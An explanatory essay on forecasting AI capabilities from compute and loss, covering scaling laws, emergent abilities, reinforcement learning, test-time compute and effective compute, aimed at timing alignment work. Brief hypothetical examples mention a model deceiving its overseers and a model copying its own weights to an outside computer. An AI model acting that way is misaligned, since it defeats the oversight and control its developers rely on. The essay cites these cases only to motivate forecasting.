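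OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published chart shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group, and the predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI set aside the hardest problems because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. The method needs problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts, so it predicted how much better GPT-4 would do on problems that smaller models could already solve occasionally.

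A factor of 1,000 may be more than developers can usually count on. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested similar forecasts on GSM8K and a harder mathematics benchmark, using models from the open Pythia family. Their target model was trained with 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. On GSM8K, forecasts from compute became reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, and even then the error was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a model that solves 13.5% of problems, that means a forecast of about 11% or 17%. They also fitted pass rates to the probability that a model assigns to a worked solution. The constants in this fit were stable over about five orders of magnitude, but its forecasts were about as accurate overall as the others.

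Forecasts also get worse when the target model comes from a different family. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fits a scaling law using only two sizes of Llama 2 model and the length of the prompt. For the larger Llama 2 70B, with five times the compute, the law's errors on arithmetic, common sense and translation were between 0.2 and 3.1 points. For Google's Gemma 2 27B, with 13 times the compute, they were between 2.4 and 9.9 points. The largest error, 26 points on common sense, was for the small Gemma 2 2B, which had less compute than any model in the fit.

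### When small models score near zero

A forecaster who wants warning of a new ability cannot wait for small models to show it. One possible solution is to make the task easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of the solution to each problem and varied how much. They found that accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint, even for models that almost never succeed without one, and that a bigger hint has much the same effect as more compute. So they fitted a single formula to both,

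accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

where C is the logarithm of compute, H is the size of the hint, and σ is a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1. L and A are the lower and upper limits of that curve in this formula (L is not the loss), and F is a floor that represents models with too little ability to register. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real task.

They tested this on Marin's Delphi models. Those trained with less than 10²² FLOP solve at most 2% of GSM8K problems, while the one trained with 10²³ FLOP solves 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted a score 13 points too low for the 10²³ FLOP model, and adding models up to 10²² FLOP barely helped. The hinted forecast was within 3 points using only the models up to 10²⁰ FLOP. For another model family, an ordinary fit to the two smallest models predicted that the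 largest would score almost 100% on a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

These are strong results, though van Adrichem and colleagues obtained them for models that already existed. The best Delphi forecasts used a stronger model as a teacher, which was given the full solution and nudged the weaker model's choice of each token. Simpler hints, which put part of the solution in the prompt, gave forecasts that were far too high or far too low when extrapolating beyond a factor of ten, and only their average was accurate. The forecasts also relied on several training runs for most model sizes. With one run per size, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

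| Model and task | Method | Extrapolation factor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, ARC Challenge | Two-step | 3,800 | Slightly too low, no figure given |
| GPT-4, HumanEval without the hardest problems | Direct | 1,000 | Small on the published chart, no figure given |
| Apple's models, 12 benchmarks | Direct | Up to 6.7 | 2.0 points on average |
| Llama 2 70B, three kinds of task | Direct | 5 | 0.2 to 3.1 points |
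| Gemma 2 27B, the same tasks | Direct, other family | 13 | 2.4 to 9.9 points |
| Largest Delphi model, GSM8K | Direct | 1,000 | 13 points |
| Largest Delphi model, GSM8K | Hinted | 1,000 | Within 3 points |

### How often the fits fail

Published forecasts probably make task performance look more predictable than it is, because researchers choose which benchmarks to report. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 tasks (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

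This doesn't mean that 61% of forecasts fail, because Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if a simple transformation of the loss gave a straight line. A task that follows a clear S-curve could therefore count as unpredictable even though a forecaster might be able to use the curve. Some of the irregularity also came from how researchers ran the tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study, apparently because the models' losses were too similar. But a developer with only one set of small models would not know which of these explanations applied.

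The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two different corpora on one reading-comprehension task. When they measured loss on web pages, models trained on one corpus seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the other, but the apparent order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

A lower loss is therefore good evidence of greater ability only among models with similar training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. The link between loss and capability is weak across models trained on different data. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning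 models from six families by their loss on web text. This ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the models' ranking on hard reasoning tests. The correlation rose to 0.81 when they ranked the models using several statistics about how closely each model's predictions followed an expert's solution. Similar measures taken early in a training run also roughly halved the error in forecasting accuracy at up to 18 times the compute.

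Better loss forecasts would not remove all of the error in predicting task performance. Hu and colleagues used logistic curves to predict accuracy from each model's true loss, so the only error came from the step from loss to accuracy, and it still averaged 3.56 points over 66 tasks. A neural network they trained to extrapolate scores had an error of 1.99 points without seeing the future loss. It used the probabilities of individual tokens and the scores from the first fifth of the run, so the detail that an average loss leaves out seems useful.

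### Larger models that did worse

On some tasks, a forecaster who extrapolates from small models will be wrong even about whether performance improves or worsens with scale. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public competition, collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was worth making, given the odds and how it turned out. The right answer depends on the odds, but the outcome can easily mislead a model.

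On a task that involves judging whether a bet was a good decision, accuracy fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI cites this task as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. A plausible explanation is that small models mostly guess, larger ones learn the shortcut of judging a bet by its result, and still larger ones learn to ignore the result. Someone who had seen only the first two stages would probably have predicted that GPT-4 would do very badly.

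Performance on single problems can also get worse with scale, even when the benchmark's average rises smoothly. OpenAI notes that this sometimes happens on individual HumanEval problems. As with any other bend, a broken scaling law can describe such a reversal only after some model has reached it.

### Average scores

Average scores are easier to forecast because averaging smooths out much of this irregularity. If errors on 46 tasks were independent and about 10 points each, the error in their average would be only about 1.5 points. The errors are not independent, because a mistake in the loss forecast shifts many of them in the same direction, but some of the noise still cancels. Gadre and colleagues, who supplied the 46 tasks, had found a nearly straight-line relationship between loss and the logarithm of average error across tasks, which is consistent with the 39% figure.

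There may also be a single general factor that grows with compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduced the scores of thousands of models on six benchmarks to three factors, which together explained about 95% of the variation. Only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. This suggests that compute predicts general ability better than it predicts a model's particular strengths, though six benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about general ability.

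Average scores might be enough to estimate when AI will match experts across most cognitive work. They are much less useful for predicting when a model will be able to design a pathogen or deceive its overseers, because a model can perform well above its average in a few fields.

### Attainable scores after post-training

Almost all the forecasts above concern models straight after pretraining, but developers release models only after post-training, which can raise scores a lot. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute after the usual post-training. They collected results for about 7,000 models and fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile, the score that only the top 2% of models at each level of compute exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on a broad test of knowledge called MMLU-Pro and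 54% on hard competition mathematics.

They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, too many of the new models scored above it.

The stability on the four benchmarks is less impressive than it seems, because the measure behind it does not test the role of compute very hard. On average over all six benchmarks, a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points, against 2.2 for the S-curve. On a measure that also accounts for how far scores are from the line, the S-curve's error was about 20% lower than the flat line's. Zhang and colleagues also checked the curves only over the range of compute that the older and newer models shared. Their results show that the relationship between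 compute and attainable scores can last for some months, but not that it holds for models with more compute than any in the fit.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of this may be due to extra compute, since developers can train a model of fixed size on more text. But the larger rise on mathematics suggests that it gained far more from new methods, of which reinforcement learning is the most obvious candidate. A curve fitted to the early mathematics scores would have greatly underestimated the later ones.

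### Emergent abilities

The hardest question is whether forecasters can anticipate abilities that small models lack entirely. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their definition, which *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes, adds that extrapolating from small models would not have predicted the ability. Typically, the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, and models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. Accuracy was close to zero until about 10²² FLOP, then suddenly began to climb.

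In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so the score stays flat while a model goes from mostly wrong to nearly right. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that the jumps disappear if researchers plot the probability of the correct tokens instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the argument mathematically. It assumes that a model's underlying skill is z = a log s + b, where s is scale, and that the test counts a success only if z is greater than a threshold τ. The score then jumps from 0 to 1 at log s = (τ − b)/a, although skill grows steadily with log s.

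The reply clearly explains some cases, but not all of them. The table of 50-token answers shows how a steady gain per token can look like a sudden one. Hinted scaling laws support the same view, because they revealed a usable trend in models that had seemed unable to do mathematics. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports sharp transitions in continuous measures too, including the loss on individual examples and models' internal representations during a single training run. The overall loss could still fall smoothly if many such transitions happen at different times.

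In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss instead of compute, using checkpoints from models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On three of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, performance still had a clear tipping point as loss fell. If an ability reliably appears at a certain loss, developers who know that loss can forecast when a planned model will reach it, but they can learn the value only from a model that has already passed it.

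Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the cause, the jump may be what matters. A model that tries to copy its own weights to an outside computer fails if it gets only nine of the ten steps right. A smooth underlying trend helps only if somebody measures it, which requires them to have thought of the task and to know what a correct answer looks like, so that they can check the probability the model assigns to it.

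This seriously limits forecasts of superhuman ability. Hinted scaling laws need a worked solution to each problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to build tests of this kind that the best models have not already mastered. If no expert can solve a problem, there may be no solution to take hints from. Forecasting loss doesn't remove this limitation, because we cannot tell from a forecast of loss alone what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached. Shah and colleagues' plan can tolerate only limited surprises, and we cannot judge from the successful forecasts how common surprises will be, because each was for a task that somebody had already chosen to test.

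## Capability gains that pretraining compute does not capture

The forecasts so far use pretraining compute to predict loss, and loss to predict scores. Developers can now also make a model more capable by giving it more reinforcement learning, letting it think for longer when someone uses it, or improving the algorithms and data so that each FLOP of pretraining improves the model more. As a result, a given level of capability no longer corresponds to a single amount of pretraining compute.

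### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's o3 is much more capable than its GPT-4o, although the two have almost the same pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and Faisal (2026) reports the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

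| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI measured these losses on its own text and in its own units, so they are not comparable with the losses of around 2 from the Hoffmann formula. The first three OpenAI models differ in loss by no more than 0.002. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, and it scores 10 points above GPT-4o but 12 points below o3. OpenAI therefore gained less from a better pretrained model than from o3, whose loss is practically the same as GPT-4o's. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

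*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer, and the scores do not separate the effect of training from the effect of this extra reasoning time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise finds only that the acceleration in ECI scores roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

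The pattern may extend over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's published losses barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of the company's progress over that time came from post-training and reasoning. This longer comparison is less reliable because OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text and changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the measured losses. The tokenizer change should not affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

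### How reinforcement learning scales

In the kind of reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, the model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Training makes the tokens of attempts that score above the average more likely and those of attempts that score below it less likely. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 out of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is weighted by 0.75 and each failure by −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

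Reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently, because the model may generate thousands of tokens for a training signal that shows only whether one answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that it provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction. In October 2025 he estimated that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.

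Ord took the estimate from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, which have no numbers on the compute axis. In the first, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. In the second, o1 and o3 together covered four orders of magnitude of compute, and the score rose from about 26% to 88%. A straight line through the first chart implies that raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 4,000 times as much compute, and a line through the second implies about 7,000 times. Ord's 10,000 is therefore a round figure, based on one company's models and one kind of test.

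Gains at this rate were still cheap at first because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, doing ten times as much raises the total cost by only about 9%. But once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other companies were not far behind, so he concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over.

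The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that a FLOP of reinforcement learning goes on buying about as much as it did for o1 and o3. Better methods can change that. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how much the choice of method matters. They describe each training run by the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

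where R is the share of attempts that succeed, C is reinforcement-learning compute and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it climbs.

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it accurately predicted performance over the next 50,000. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 45,000. These fits extrapolated by factors of 2 and 2.8, far smaller than the factor of 10,000 for GPT-4's loss. They also predicted only a later stage of the same run, measured on problems held out from the training set.

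The ceiling varied considerably with the recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, whereas repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. Letting the model write longer answers also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones, so a developer who compares methods at a single small compute budget may choose the wrong one.

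The curves are steeper than Ord's line but do not necessarily contradict it. In one set of runs, B was about 2 for the best recipe, which means that going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain took only about four times the compute. But this is progress towards one recipe's own ceiling, on problems much like the training problems. If the ceiling is 0.61, no amount of extra compute will bring the score to 80%. Ord's line covers a much wider range of compute, over which OpenAI also moved from one model to the next. A series of steep curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last, could look like a single shallow curve when plotted over that range, though OpenAI has not published enough to check this.

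The capability a model reaches through reinforcement learning also depends on the pretrained model. The larger model that Khatri and colleagues trained surpassed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The total FLOP used in pretraining and reinforcement learning is therefore a poor guide to capability unless we also know how it was split between them.

### S-curve or straight line

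Some researchers replace the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, so that the fit has no ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two and shows mathematically why both should fit well over a limited range, which makes them hard to tell apart. In an invented example, the possible gain is 40 percentage points, B is 1, and the straight line is tangent to the S-curve at its midpoint.

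| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Gain on the S-curve | Gain on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 points | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 26.7 points | 26.9 points |
| 10 | 36.4 points | 43.0 points |
| 100 | 39.6 points | 66.1 points |

The two predictions differ by 0.2 points at twice the compute, too little for an ordinary test to detect, but by 26 points at a hundred times the compute.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both the straight line and the S-curve to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to nearly twice the compute. The model stayed closer to the straight line when it trained only on mathematics, but its progress levelled off and the S-curve fitted better when it trained on mathematics and code. Both predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over many tests, but much less so for coding and planning. Earlier work had mostly tested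 models on the same kind of problem they trained on. Cheng and colleagues also list three other studies from 2026. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps, Tan and colleagues fitted model size, data and compute jointly for mathematics, and Shen and colleagues related the returns from reinforcement learning to the earlier pretraining.

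There is also some doubt about what reinforcement learning adds. Cheng and colleagues often found that it raised a model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt but reduced the share of problems it could solve in 1,024 attempts. This suggests that the training makes the model rely more on approaches it already had, at the expense of rarer ones. If this were its only effect, researchers could estimate the gains in advance by sampling many answers from the pretrained model. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, reinforcement learning raised the success rate both on one attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and on 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues show that making rare strategies more common could produce even this result, but a forecaster would have needed to know which rare strategies to look for.

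### Compute at the time of use

A developer can also raise a finished model's score by letting it use more compute on each task, for example to write a longer chain of reasoning or to run several copies that work together. Researchers call this test-time scaling. Ord found from OpenAI's o1 chart that about 100 times more compute per answer raised the AIME score from 20% to 80%. He estimates that the same gain from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times more training compute. He also thinks that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning, around 30 times longer in one example, and that reinforcement learning mattered largely because it taught them to use the extra length.

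Training is a one-off cost, but users pay for test-time compute on every task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now complete larger tasks, which would also have cost more if a person had done them. The bill can therefore rise without developers buying capability with it. If an AI system takes on a job ten times as long and uses ten times the compute, it has not become more expensive relative to human labour. Only an increase in that relative cost shows that a developer is spending more to get the same work done.

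The gains from extra test-time compute depend on whether a model can benefit from more of it than it used in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) considers models whose reasoning never exceeded 100,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. Some improve as their reasoning grows to 100,000 tokens and then stop, so they do no better with a million. Tillman thinks o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two of the earliest reasoning models, were like this. Other models keep improving at a million tokens or more, which he calls compute extrapolation. He argues that laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields.

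Tillman chooses N so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used N FLOP or less. The largest amount used on any task would be a worse threshold, because it could come from a single unusual task, and a model is unlikely to learn much from one task. If almost every task took 10¹⁷ FLOP and one took 10²¹, N would still be about 10¹⁷ in a large run.

He then describes compute extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the share of the expected improvement that the model achieves beyond N. Suppose a model scores 60% at N and had been gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. At 100N the old trend would give 80%. If the model scores 70%, it has achieved half of the expected 20 points, so its slope is 0.5.

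Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can check whether it is making progress. Either number is harder to measure from outside, because companies do not publish how much compute each task used in training. Testing for dangerous capabilities also becomes harder. A larger budget will not help a model of the first kind that fails at N, but a model of the second kind that fails at an evaluator's budget might still succeed for someone who uses a thousand times as much compute. A forecast of what a training run will produce is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much compute the model may use per task.

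### Effective compute

Improvements in algorithms and data change how much compute a developer needs in the first place. Researchers account for them with effective compute, the amount an older method would have needed to get the same result. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a worked conversion with invented numbers:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP.
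2. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and improved algorithms.
3. From the scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms, it calculates that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model.
4. It divides 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ and gets an efficiency gain of about 3.3.

In 2025 terms, the new model has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the older model's. A factor of 3 comes from more compute and a factor of 3.3 from better algorithms. The third step is an extrapolation, because the company never trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and the old algorithms. Any error in the old curve therefore carries over into the estimate.

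Estimates of past gains from better algorithms vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and the rest to better pretraining algorithms. It estimated that the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, improved performance as much as using 3 to 46 times as much compute would have.

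According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the same line of work implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold over those years. Whitfill later argued that developers tended to use better algorithms in larger runs, which makes the effects of algorithms and scale hard to separate, and that the true total may be about ten times smaller. The corresponding annual gains are closer, at about 2.5-fold and twofold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that improvements can yield less together than separate tests would suggest, so multiplying individual gains tends to overstate the total.

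### Better data and better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to separate the effect of data from that of the model recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training corpus and a published recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings), then trained models with different combinations of corpus and recipe. The earliest recipe was that of GPT-2 and the latest was that of OLMo-2, an open model from 2025. The earliest corpus had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later corpora drew on far more of the web and were filtered much more carefully.

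The comparison used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because models trained on different text are hard to compare by loss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and improvements in models raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent, so a new corpus helped old and new recipes by similar amounts. If the gains multiply fully, the total is about 44-fold, or a little less than a doubling each year.

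These results come from very small models. GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute, and at that scale the balance could be quite different and the 12-fold gain from data could shrink. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps a small model more because it has little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model can absorb almost any text, and if its developers filter too strictly, they run short of new text and have to repeat what they have, which helps less.

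The 3.7-fold gain from models could be an underestimate for the opposite reason. Much research on architecture aims to prevent problems that appear only in large runs, such as unstable training or a shortage of memory. A method that makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP possible may show no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the old method also works. Patel and Han consider preventing such problems the main contribution of model research, but their experiment was not designed to measure it.

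### Gains that depend on scale

An algorithm is scale-dependent if its benefit changes with the size of the training run. Davidson illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In his invented example, such a model is 1.1 times as efficient as a standard model at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the benefit grows by the same factor with each order of magnitude of compute, that factor is about 1.3, and the design would be equivalent to 1.8 times as much compute at 10²² FLOP and 6.7 times as much at 10²⁷. A researcher who tested it at 10²² and assumed a fixed benefit would underestimate its benefit at 10²⁷ almost fourfold. Chen and colleagues' growing architecture is a real design whose advantage seems to increase with scale.

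Scale-dependence also makes it harder to separate gains from algorithms and gains from compute. If a company discovers an algorithm and then trains larger models with it, some of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from the larger runs. Davidson proposes removing this effect by testing the new algorithms with the old amount of compute. In his example, the 2026 algorithms at 10²⁵ FLOP match what the 2025 algorithms would do with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so removing the effect lowers the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. He guesses that the real difference is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their compute does not grow much in that time. The distinction matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve algorithms rapidly while compute stayed roughly fixed.

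### Gains that depend on the task

Even at one scale, an efficiency gain can vary widely with the test. For example, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company Magic measured how well its own pretraining recipe and several open models predicted three kinds of text. It then used a scaling law to estimate how much less compute its recipe needed to match each open model.

| Model that Magic matched | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
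|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29 times less | 24 times less | 72 times less |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 times less | 45 times less | 127 times less |
| Kimi K2 | 31 times less | 41 times less | 58 times less |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47 times less | 35 times less | 15 times less |

Magic's advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro is largest in mathematics, while its advantage over Nemotron 3 Ultra is smallest there, possibly because Nemotron's developers trained it on more mathematics. Companies have an interest in showing large advantages. Part of the advantage may also reflect different aims. Patel and Han note that developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because it is cheaper to run. Such a model looks inefficient if one counts only training FLOP, even when it saves money overall.

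These multipliers exclude gains from reinforcement learning and test-time compute, because Magic measured only the loss of pretrained models. GPT-4o and o3 would have about the same effective compute on this measure. Researchers can include those gains by comparing finished models on tasks, as Davidson's method allows, but the result then depends on how long each model is allowed to think. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* similarly argues that the same amount of raw FLOP produces different gains at different stages of training.

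### Consequences for a range of compute

Figures that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 show that raw compute has become a misleading measure of capability. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some of the most capable models available. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies there that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

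GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so these much more capable models used less than five times as much. If their compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's level, it would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also recommended that regulation of large developers' models start at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is a tenth of the threshold it supported earlier.

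A range for alignment methods would go out of date in the same way. In the earlier example, the threshold was 10²⁸ FLOP and the range ran from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹. If that forecast is correct for the training methods of 2026 and efficiency then triples each year, a developer could reach the same capability in 2029 with 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the bottom of the range. The alignment methods would then have to work on a system that their developers had not expected to need them.

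Stating the range in effective compute avoids this problem, because 10²⁸ FLOP "by the methods of 2026" always refers to the same methods. However, the conversion from physical to effective compute is uncertain. In Davidson's example, the multiplier for one algorithm differs by a factor of 3.6 between two scales, and in Magic's figures, the multiplier against Nemotron differs by a factor of 3 between two kinds of text. Either difference could put a planned model's effective compute half an order of magnitude away from what its developers expect. A useful range would therefore specify the reference method, the scale and tasks used to measure efficiency, and the compute allowed per task.

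Two models with the same effective compute could differ in how hard they are to align. Faisal reports Kaplan's concern that a limit on pretraining loss would encourage laboratories to build smaller pretrained models and rely more on post-training, which might be less safe. An alignment method that works on a model trained with little reinforcement learning may fail on an equally capable model trained with much more, so developers would need to test the method on different mixes of pretraining and reinforcement learning as well as different amounts of compute.

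## Loss and capability trends in frontier models, 2022 to 2026

The compute needed for a given capability keeps changing, so a forecaster might ignore compute and extend the trend in the models that leading developers have already built. Until recently, nobody outside the companies could do this for loss, because developers didn't publish their figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published theirs. Improvement in OpenAI's loss and in the main public measures of capability has suddenly accelerated since 2022, though at different times. A straight line fitted before either acceleration would have underestimated the models that followed.

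### The published loss curves

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the log-perplexity (loss) of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Base models have finished pretraining but not post-training. OpenAI measured all of them on the same code from its own codebase, which it kept out of training. Pachocki thinks that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict data, so people should track progress in prediction. He published the figures even though they help competitors, because he wants developers to use loss in shared safety standards.

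At METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to these figures. A line of this kind has the form

loss = a − s₁t up to the date t*, and a − s₁t* − s₂(t − t*) after it

Here t is the release date in years, a is the loss at the start, and s₁ and s₂ are the yearly falls in loss before and after the bend at t*. The best fit put the bend in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Cotra and colleagues fitted these four constants to at most 13 models and left out OpenAI's latest internal model. The steep part therefore depends on a few models from a nine-month period.

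Even so, the change is large. Between the bend and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the fitted line fell by about 0.12, more than in the previous four years. Extending the old slope to November would have predicted a loss about 0.10 too high. That error is about twenty times the error of Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model, although the two forecasts concern loss on different text.

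Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls. It runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, and its lowest point is an unreleased system, the most capable that Anthropic uses internally. According to Faisal, Kaplan warned that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A lower loss for one company does not mean that its models predict text better.

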